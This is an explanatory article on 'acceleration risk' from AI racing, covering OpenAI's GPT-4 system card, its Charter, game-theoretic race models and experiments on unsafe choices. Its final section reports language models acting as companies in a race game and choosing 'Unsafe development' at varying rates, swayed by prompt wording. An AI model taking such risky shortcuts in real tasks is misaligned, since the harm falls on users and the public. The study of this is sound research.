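# Acceleration risk: AI racing, safety standards and the case for delaying releases

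## What is acceleration risk, and what did OpenAI say about it before GPT-4?

Acceleration risk is the danger that racing between AI developers lowers their safety standards, spreads bad norms among them and brings advanced AI sooner. The term comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which used it in the March 2023 system card for GPT-4, then its newest language model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

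OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve areas of risk. Most concern what the model might produce for its user, such as false statements, hate speech, advice on weapons or insecure code. Acceleration is unusual on that list because the harm would come through other companies. Rivals learn from a strong new model what is technically possible and what customers will pay for, and they may respond by spending more, training sooner and testing less, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

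OpenAI gave acceleration risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4. This reason holds only if a developer can slow a race, or make it safer, by waiting. The GPT-4 system card's evidence for that is a forecasting exercise, which OpenAI described in a few sentences without figures.

### From training to release

A large language model goes through several stages before the public can use it. Training usually has two steps. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, which gives it most of its abilities. The developer then fine-tunes it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. Once the model works, the developer can deploy it internally, which means its own staff use the unreleased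 model for AI research and other work. The developer can also give limited access to outside testers, partner companies or customers on a waiting list. Public release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays.

In practice the stages overlap. The GPT-4 entries below come from the system card and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*. OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023, and Guzman (2023) covered the launch for Fortune the same day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

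| Stage | What OpenAI did with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Training | Finished in August 2022, according to the card, though fine-tuning evidently went on |
| Internal deployment | Staff used the model in support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate AI outputs |
| Limited access | More than 50 outside experts probed the model for flaws (OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022); one partner company worked with image input |
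| Public release | From 14 March 2023 paying ChatGPT subscribers had access up to a usage cap, and programmers could join a waiting list |

The August date probably marks the end of GPT-4's training to predict the next word, and much of the work that followed was also a kind of training. In the system card, OpenAI compared two fine-tuned versions: GPT-4-early, which had minimal safety measures, and GPT-4-launch, which its staff were still testing on 10 March 2023, four days before the launch.

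A developer can slow down by delaying a release or by pausing training. In a release delay, it keeps a trained model from the public, whether or not its own staff use it. This hides the model from rivals and customers, but the developer can still train a successor and have the unreleased model write some of the code. In a training pause, the developer stops training a model or a class of models, while older models stay on sale. OpenAI's wait before releasing GPT-4 was a release delay. Neither the GPT-4 system card nor the launch post mentions any halt to training, and the company's programmers could use the model before outside customers could.

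### Section 2.12, sentence by sentence

In section 2.12 of the card, on acceleration, OpenAI said it was concerned about how developing and deploying systems like GPT-4 might affect AI research and development at large. It was particularly worried that racing could lower safety standards, spread "bad norms" and bring "accelerated AI timelines". It said all three heighten the risks to society, and called them together "acceleration risk".

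Safety standards are the testing, safeguards and disclosure that a developer requires of itself before it uses or releases a model. They decline when, for example, a company cuts a test period from months to weeks because a competitor has announced a launch date. Norms are the conduct that developers consider ordinary. If one developer releases a thinly tested product and suffers no consequences, others may start to consider that normal. AI timelines are how long people expect AI to take to reach a stated level of capability, and shorter timelines leave less time for safety research and lawmaking.

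These effects can occur separately. Developers with enough money could race and still test thoroughly, shortening timelines without lowering standards. A company could also drop a safeguard to save costs without speeding up the next generation of models. Evidence that releases speed up research is therefore not evidence that they make developers careless, and each link needs its own support. OpenAI offered no argument of its own for these links. For background, it referred readers to *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which models AI development as a race.

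The card also contains a second idea of acceleration. In the preceding section, on economic impacts, OpenAI called it plausible that AI will speed up technological development in general, and especially the development of better AI systems. It referred readers to the acceleration section (2.12) for that discussion, but that section does not cover the subject. The omission matters for release delays because any speed-up from a developer's use of its own model can begin during internal deployment, and delaying public release does not prevent it.

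OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how changing features of GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, communication strategy and method of commercialization, might affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it judged expertise by people's numerical track record in forecasting competitions, and cites *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner about people who do unusually well at such predictions.

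Choosing forecasters this way has an obvious merit, since a good record is harder to fake than a title. It helps less with the question OpenAI had. Take as an indicator the event *I* that a rival releases a comparable model within a year (an invented example). To estimate what a delay would do, a forecaster needs two probabilities, and the predicted effect is the difference between them:

effect of delay = P(*I* | later launch) − P(*I* | launch as planned)

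Only one of the two launches happens. Its outcome can show whether the forecaster did well on that launch, but nobody can score the estimated difference between the two without observing the other. A forecaster's record on questions with known answers is some reason to trust such an estimate, though a weaker one than it would be for an ordinary forecast.

OpenAI reported that the forecasters predicted several things would reduce acceleration. It named two: delaying GPT-4's deployment by a further six months, and communicating about it more quietly than OpenAI had about GPT-3, an earlier model. It gave no result for commercialization. OpenAI also wrote here of reducing "acceleration", although the question had been about acceleration risk. The wording may be loose, but if OpenAI meant it strictly, the forecasts concerned only speed and left open whether a delay would protect safety standards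 or norms.

OpenAI did not give the forecasts' numbers, the indicators, the size of the expected effect, the number of forecasters or how far they disagreed. Readers can tell that the forecasters expected a delay to reduce acceleration risk, but not whether the reduction would be large enough to justify waiting six months or too small to notice. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

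OpenAI added that, in its recent deployments, quiet communication had proved to have limited effect, particularly when a product offers new capabilities that people can easily try for themselves. It did not name a product, but it was probably referring to ChatGPT, released a few months earlier. OpenAI also did not report whether it had followed the advice. Its launch post did little to play the model down, opening with GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which was around the top 10% of test takers.

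OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the model, omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Any company in a race would give the first reason. This secrecy makes a model harder for rivals to copy, but it also makes the developer's claims harder for outsiders to check.

At the end of section 2.12, OpenAI reports that it evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and found that the effect would most likely come through greater demand for competitors' products abroad. It did not explain how this demand would speed up development. Presumably, customers and governments that see GPT-4 at work would want an equivalent from a supplier closer to home, and their money would fund that supplier's next model. If so, the public launch starts the process, and delaying the release postpones it.

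OpenAI said the same analysis produced a lengthy list of structural factors that can speed up AI development. It named four: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the transfer of tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how) between scientists, and existing export control agreements. OpenAI did not explain how export controls, which are meant to hold other countries back, could speed up development. One possible explanation is that a country that cannot buy a technology has more reason to build its own. A developer's choice of launch date has little influence on any of the four factors.

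### The six months taken and the six months forecast

According to Section 2.12, OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision of the model before launching GPT-4 in March 2023. The forecasters made their prediction about a further six-month delay, which OpenAI did not adopt and which would have moved the launch to the middle of September.

OpenAI reported that people it had picked for their judgment expected a longer wait to reduce acceleration. In that section, it did not report any prediction about the months it had already waited, or any measurement of how they affected the race, so the forecast is not an endorsement of the wait that took place.

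OpenAI gave no specific reason for turning that option down. The closest it came was later in the card, where it described the launch as a balance between minimizing the risks of deployment, enabling good uses and learning from deployment. On that view, waiting has drawbacks because the public goes without a useful product and the developer learns less about how people use and misuse it. The position is coherent, but without knowing the size of the forecast effect, nobody outside the company can judge whether OpenAI struck the balance well.

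It is also unclear how much of the wait was due to acceleration risk, which OpenAI called "one of the reasons". The months also went into outside testing, retraining the model to refuse harmful requests, and building systems to detect abuse, all of which the company might have wanted anyway for its users and reputation. Concern about racing may have added several weeks, or nothing if the other work needed the whole period. The card's closing advice to other developers doesn't suggest that the subject was a high priority, since none of the four steps OpenAI urged on them concerns racing or the timing of a launch.

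The length of the wait varies between versions of the text. Some early readers correctly quoted the passage with "eight months", because the first version of the technical report, dated 15 March 2023, includes the system card and gives that figure. The card on OpenAI's website gives six months, with a footnote that some safety work began earlier, such as tests of earlier checkpoints (saved states of a model still in training). The launch post also gives six months, and it did so at launch, since the programmer Simon Willison copied the sentence onto his blog on 14 March. According to the card, preparation began in early August 2022, a little over seven months before the launch, which matches neither figure. OpenAI probably counted different activities in each case, and the difference does not affect the argument.

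### The Charter's clause on a late race

The footnote to the opening sentence of section 2.12 quotes a promise from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development might become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

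This commitment goes further than delaying a release or pausing training, because OpenAI would stop competing altogether. But it applies only if another project is ahead, is close to AGI, and is, in OpenAI's judgment, safety-conscious and guided by the right values. The Charter names no outside body to decide whether these conditions are met. The clause would not apply if OpenAI distrusted its rival or was itself in front. Section 2.12 is mostly about the second case, in which a leading developer's launch prompts others to race. The clause gave OpenAI no guidance on when to release GPT-4.

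Helping another project would not necessarily buy time either. Two projects that join forces no longer need to cut corners to compete with each other, which protects safety standards, but the one that receives help might well reach AGI sooner. The Charter also committed OpenAI to keeping pace in a competition whose final stage it considered dangerous. In the section on technical leadership, OpenAI wrote that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

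OpenAI repeated the promise shortly before GPT-4 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 post that describes the clause as one about helping other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them late in AGI development. The clause was still in the Charter on the company's website in August 2026, but by then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published a newer set of principles without it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. This version has no trigger and no promise to stop competing, but it does cover a situation that the Charter left out, in which OpenAI needs to hold back even though nobody else is ahead.

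## Why would competing developers take less care?

OpenAI relied on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for the argument that racing lowers safety standards. In their model, every team knows that careless work can end in disaster and wants to avoid one. The winner may still take few precautions, because precautions slow a team down, and each team would accept some risk of disaster to keep a rival from winning.

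The argument is based on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game-theoretic model can show that certain incentives would make sensible developers careless, but not that AI companies face those incentives. Some economists have described conditions under which competition makes firms more careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

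Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, since the race ends with the first AI.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this sense can come from lost profit as well as hatred. A company that expects to lose half the value of success if a rival succeeds first has an enmity of 0.5.

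Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the most capable team leads the runner-up by Δ. This lead is in units of capability, not months. The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a team with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level 0.2 higher than the runner-up's and still tie with it.

The leader would like to be as safe as possible without losing, so it has to consider what would tempt the runner-up to cut its own precautions. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up has two options:

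- It can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake, for which it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

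The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if that number is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same rule.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat and no more than 0.2 if it overtakes, so it doesn't overtake. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would have expected 0.3 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would have overtaken. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

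In this version of the race, the runner-up never wins, but the leader still gives up safety because of what a close rival could do. Anything that helps rivals catch up, possibly including the leader's own product launches, therefore makes it harder for the leader to take precautions.

When two teams are equally capable, the lead is zero, so under this rule the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. With an enmity of 0.5, both teams would have done far better by agreeing on total safety and leaving the winner to chance, for an expected payoff of 0.75 each. Instead they get nothing, because the smallest cut in safety is enough to win the race. Luck plays a larger part in real research, where a slightly shorter test period makes a company only slightly more likely to be first, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the numbers.

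### More teams and more information

To find the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a ceiling µ equally likely. A higher µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Safety only ranges from 0 to 1, so when µ is 5, a much more skilled team wins whatever precautions it takes. When µ is close to 0, teams get ahead mainly by taking fewer precautions, and they all end up taking almost none.

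The authors then compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own, as might happen when nobody can tell how hard the problem is. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
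|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone knows everything, this is because the top two teams tend to be closer together in a larger field, and the leader is less safe when its lead is smaller. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so with µ at 1 it falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

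The last two rows show the exception. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. In this situation, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a result that surprised the authors. A team in that position can't tell how close the race is, so a small cut in safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by only ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the added risk is ε/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1 therefore choose total safety, but they have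 a 42% chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities.

It is less clear whether teams should know their own capabilities but not their rivals'. At maximum enmity, this is at least as safe as knowing every team's capabilities. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be more dangerous. In the table's third row, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capabilities, compared with 42% when they know every team's.

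In this model, the dangerous knowledge is how capable each team is. So OpenAI did little to reduce the danger by keeping secret how it trained GPT-4, because the exam results it published showed rivals how far behind they were.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended secrecy only in some cases, because it can hinder trust. They also suggested merging teams, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and directing research towards methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Some of this advice conflicts, since teams that share discoveries to reduce enmity also learn how capable the others are.

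The model covers a single race with one finish. It does not include calendar time, so it offers no support for OpenAI's worry about shorter AI timelines. It also has no customers, courts or regulators, and in it a team can never gain speed by making its system safer.

### When developers copy the careless

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team works out its best choice, but companies often copy whatever has worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who behave this way. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which higher-earning strategies spread by imitation.

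In this model, developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize and earn a small income along the way. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at a speed of 1, while unsafe developers avoid the cost and move faster. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its own winnings, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it ignores safety. It may also be caught working unsafely and lose its income for that round.

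A developer can take precautions every time, never take them, or start by taking them and then copy its rival's last move. The third strategy, often called tit for tat, is well known for sustaining cooperation in repeated games. It does not sustain safe development when the prize is close, because a careful developer has already fallen behind by the time it retaliates.

Han and colleagues call this situation the early regime, meaning that the prize is near enough to outweigh the income from each round. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The table shows a developer's expected winnings from the prize per round, calculated from the paper's payoff formulas without the small income earned each round. The winnings are scaled so that each developer gets 1 when both are safe.

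| Situation | Setback risk 0.2 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.7 | Risk 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

If the risk of a setback is 0.6, for example, an unsafe developer has a 0.4 chance of keeping its winnings. Two unsafe developers share the prize but reach it sooner, so each has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

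These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither were selfish. A developer gains by being unsafe whether its rival is safe (1.2 instead of 1) or unsafe (0.6 instead of 0). If both are therefore unsafe, each gets 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get if both were safe.

Under the formulas, developers as a group are better off being safe when the setback risk is above 1 − 1/speed, which is 0.33 at a speed of 1.5. But safe behavior spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed), which is 0.78 at the same speed. The 3 comes from comparing the two strategies against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of three halves, while a safe developer wins half against a safe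 rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds, 0.33 and 0.78, the dilemma zone. Carelessness spreads there even though it leaves every developer worse off, and regulation that enforces safety raises average winnings. Above 0.78, regulation has no effect because developers are already careful. Below 0.33, it lowers average winnings because fast, careless development brings higher winnings on average, even after the setbacks.

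That last finding needs a large caveat, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average winnings. In their main model, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. In an extension, they spread the damage among the participants in the race, which leaves the early thresholds unchanged. Their measure excludes losses to people outside the race. If an unsafe model could help someone attack a hospital's computers, the public might want regulation at a risk far below 0.33.

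When the prize is distant, income along the way matters more than being first, and developers can take too much care instead of too little. Careful strategies spread in this late regime, sometimes even where the risk of a setback is so low that taking more risks would raise the developers' average winnings. Stricter monitoring, which can help in a short race, then lowers welfare, again measured by those winnings.

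The difference between early and late races connects two of the worries OpenAI listed separately. If a launch convinces developers that AGI is a few years away rather than a few decades, they have more reason to cut corners, even if the technology is no closer than before. Han and colleagues mention that talk about how near AGI is might change the race this way, though they did not model it.

More competitors enlarge the dilemma zone in both regimes. In a short race, one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

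The zeros in the table come from the severe assumption that a safe developer gets nothing when it faces an unsafe rival, even if the rival then suffers a setback. In an actual market, customers might leave the failed company for the careful one. At a setback risk of 0.6, a careful developer that won the prize when its rival failed could expect 1.2, more than it would get by being careless too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether human players follow the pattern the model predicts.

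### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Safety work and faster development compete for the same money, chips and researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of "doom", a catastrophe for everyone.

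They find that fragmentation, the division of an industry into more firms, speeds up the industry and makes doom more likely once somebody reaches AGI. The comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, so the added danger comes entirely from how the firms use them.

A firm with no competitors gains little by hurrying. If the same firm split into two rivals, each could improve its chance of being first by moving researchers from safety to speed. If both did this, neither would be more likely to win, but AGI would arrive sooner and with less safety work done. Unlike the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, this one supports OpenAI's worry about timelines as well as its worry about standards.

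Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe just as much as the others, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

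This would explain how a company's leaders can warn the public about AI while spending billions on building it, but there are other possible explanations. The leaders may also believe that their company would handle AGI more safely than its rivals, or that the risk is smaller than the model's pessimists think.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms less safe, though they might help one with many.

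Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that when critical sectors depend on a few powerful AI companies, those companies may have an incentive to take excessive risks. A company has less reason to be careful if it expects the government to rescue it from failure.

In the model, a firm can also make the race safer by credibly committing to a slower pace, because its competitors then slow down too. The size of this effect is disputed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model, in which rivals only partly match the slowdown.

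### How customers, courts and regulators can reward care

Pharmaceutical companies also race, because being first to sell a new type of drug is worth a great deal, but they rarely compete by testing less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that this is because companies in established industries bear more of the cost of safety failures, as a result of regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces.

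Askell and colleagues accept the basic argument about racing. Speed is worth more to a company with rivals, so they expect the company to invest less in responsible development than it would without competition. But they argue that the size of this effect depends on institutions, which can change.

In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a minimum safety standard could have a large effect. In the earlier race, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4. If a regulator set the minimum slightly above 0.8, the runner-up could no longer overtake a completely safe leader, because that would require dropping below 0.8. The leader could therefore choose total safety, well above the legal minimum. This assumes that the regulator can measure safety and catch violations, which is hard when an AI model's dangerous abilities are poorly understood.

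Liability makes winning through carelessness worth less, because a company must pay for the harm its product causes. It is a weaker deterrent against the largest disasters, since a company cannot pay more in damages than everything it owns.

If customers prefer safer models and can recognize them, precautions take time but also attract sales. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this with a provider that supplies several competing firms, where both the provider and the firms can invest in safety. Competition over safety makes the firms invest more than they otherwise would. However, stronger competition also reduces their profits and leaves them less to invest, so total investment can fall.

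Thin profit margins can lead companies to take less care over safety, a danger familiar from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of early commercial airlines, which had high fixed costs and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep their fares competitive. It also notes that a risky release could damage an AI company's reputation and its users' trust, which gives the company a reason to be careful. In January 2025 its authors knew of no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so they were reasoning from economic theory and other industries.

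Medicine is also an imperfect comparison because drug companies must get strict approval before they can sell anything, and doctors and insurers favor treatments with a proven record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI development lacks these safeguards. Most AI products need little or no approval, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers find it hard to judge whether a model is safe. A buyer can try out a model's programming skills in an afternoon, but finding out whether it would help a stranger build a weapon takes experts and special tests, which the buyer may have no reason to pay for.

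The same source describes how financial firms, competing to trade faster, widely deployed automated systems before adequate circuit breakers (automatic halts to trading) were in place. Flash crashes followed, in which prices collapsed within minutes. Finance had regulators and sophisticated customers long before that, so such institutions are not enough if they adapt more slowly than the technology.

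Much of the possible harm from AI also falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. When harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace, a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing it. National regulation could help, but governments may hesitate to slow their own developers if they think other countries are not doing the same.

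### Races that are not prisoner's dilemmas

People often defend AI development by saying that if they don't build it, someone else will. This argument usually assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which stopping is a mistake whatever the others do. A forum post called *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes this and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. It makes sense to start with that estimate because it can change what kind of game the developers are in.

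In the model by Han and colleagues, when the setback risk is 0.7, a developer with a safe rival gets 1 by staying safe and 0.9 by becoming unsafe, so it has no reason to defect. But a safe developer gets nothing if its rival is unsafe. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but each is tempted to settle for a hare in case the others leave. Mutual care is stable if the developers trust one another. Without that trust, carelessness still spreads at this level of risk, because against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals an unsafe developer averages 0.675 and a safe one 0.5.

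The two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful is worthless unless somebody can punish those who break it. In a stag hunt, each developer wants to keep the promise as long as it believes the others will, so reliable information about their conduct may be enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but knowing about their precautions can help in a stag hunt.

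In another model, by Fudenberg and Koh, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, as Gan summarizes it. But developers may not agree on the risk. A company that believes the setback risk is 0.2 sees an advantage in being unsafe whatever its rivals do, while one that believes it is 0.7 would prefer that they all take care. If they compete, the worried company cannot count on the other's restraint, and the more optimistic one determines how fast both move.

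Competition can lead companies to delay AI releases as well as rush them. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI prematurely, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. But a firm may also wait so that a rival takes the first risks and it can learn from the results. The incentive to wait should be stronger where a follower can catch up quickly and customers switch easily.

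### The assumptions that decide between the two views

The argument that racing makes developers take less care requires only that safety work contribute less to development than other uses of the same money, as Askell and colleagues point out. Training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful, and a company would do that work in any race. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes time and adds little that a customer would notice, so the argument applies much more to this testing than to instruction training.

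How much care developers take also depends on the value of being first. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a single race that ends when one developer builds an extremely powerful AI and the others lose. Companies that sell similar models year after year have less to gain from releasing a month earlier and more to lose from a damaged reputation. The single race describes their situation better if they believe that the next model could speed up the development of its successors and put them permanently ahead. The same company might therefore behave differently from year to year.

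The most important assumption is probably about who bears the losses from a failure, which varies by type of harm. A company that sells insecure code to banks can expect to lose contracts and face lawsuits. But customers may not foresee a catastrophe that harms millions of strangers, and courts could never make the company pay for all the damage. Competition could therefore improve the safety that customers notice while weakening precautions against harm to everyone else. Users would benefit from a model that makes fewer mistakes and refuses more harmful requests, but its developer may not have tested as carefully for rarer and larger dangers.

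## Has competition lowered safety standards in practice?

Theorists can work out what a sensible developer would do in a race, but people don't always act sensibly. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore turned one of these races into a game and recruited people online to play it. Their results, from July 2026, only partly match the theory.

Short games between strangers are weak evidence of how AI companies behave. The companies' own record is more relevant but harder to interpret, because nobody can observe how they would behave without rivals. A study of competing biologists came closer to solving that problem.

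### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han paired their participants and told each to act as a company competing with another. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately, 2.4 against a rival who chose Safe and 2 against one who chose Unsafe. Choosing Safe earned 1 and 0.6 points respectively. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

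As in the model by Han and colleagues, the risk of a setback that wiped out a player's earnings grew in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% risk. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so losers kept their earnings from the rounds however often they had chosen Unsafe.

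The table shows the expected earnings from a race of exactly nine rounds, calculated from these rules.

| A player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, like the rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe, like the rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |

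Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a participant's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. But the two groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, and taste for risk did not significantly predict participants' choices.

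The table suggests one reason why the higher maximum risk had so little effect. A single Unsafe round is enough to get ahead of a careful rival, and it lowers expected earnings only slightly, even when the maximum risk is 90%. A player can therefore respond sensibly to risk and still play one Unsafe round.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. That group chose Unsafe more often than the other two. (A figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the test statistics and regressions both support this result.) People evidently responded to the level of risk, but not to the difference the researchers had set out to test.

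The findings most relevant to racing came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. In regressions covering 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed version, for players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. The association was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

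The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions, and barely so (p = 0.048). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite. The game's rules may also have produced part of the effect, because a player who expects to lose risks no setback by choosing Unsafe. An AI company that is behind can still release a dangerous model.

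A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they could not compare people in a race with people working alone. Their results suggest how carelessness might spread once a race has begun, but they don't show that the race made anyone careless.

### Language models as players

In August 2026, a larger team that included both researchers repeated the game with AI models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time.

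The models also differed in what their choices depended on. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players was a stronger predictor for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk was a stronger predictor for two of the Gemini models.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. This pattern resembles fear of falling behind. But the apparent effect of competition depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers described the company's executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% for leaders and 50% for the player in last place.

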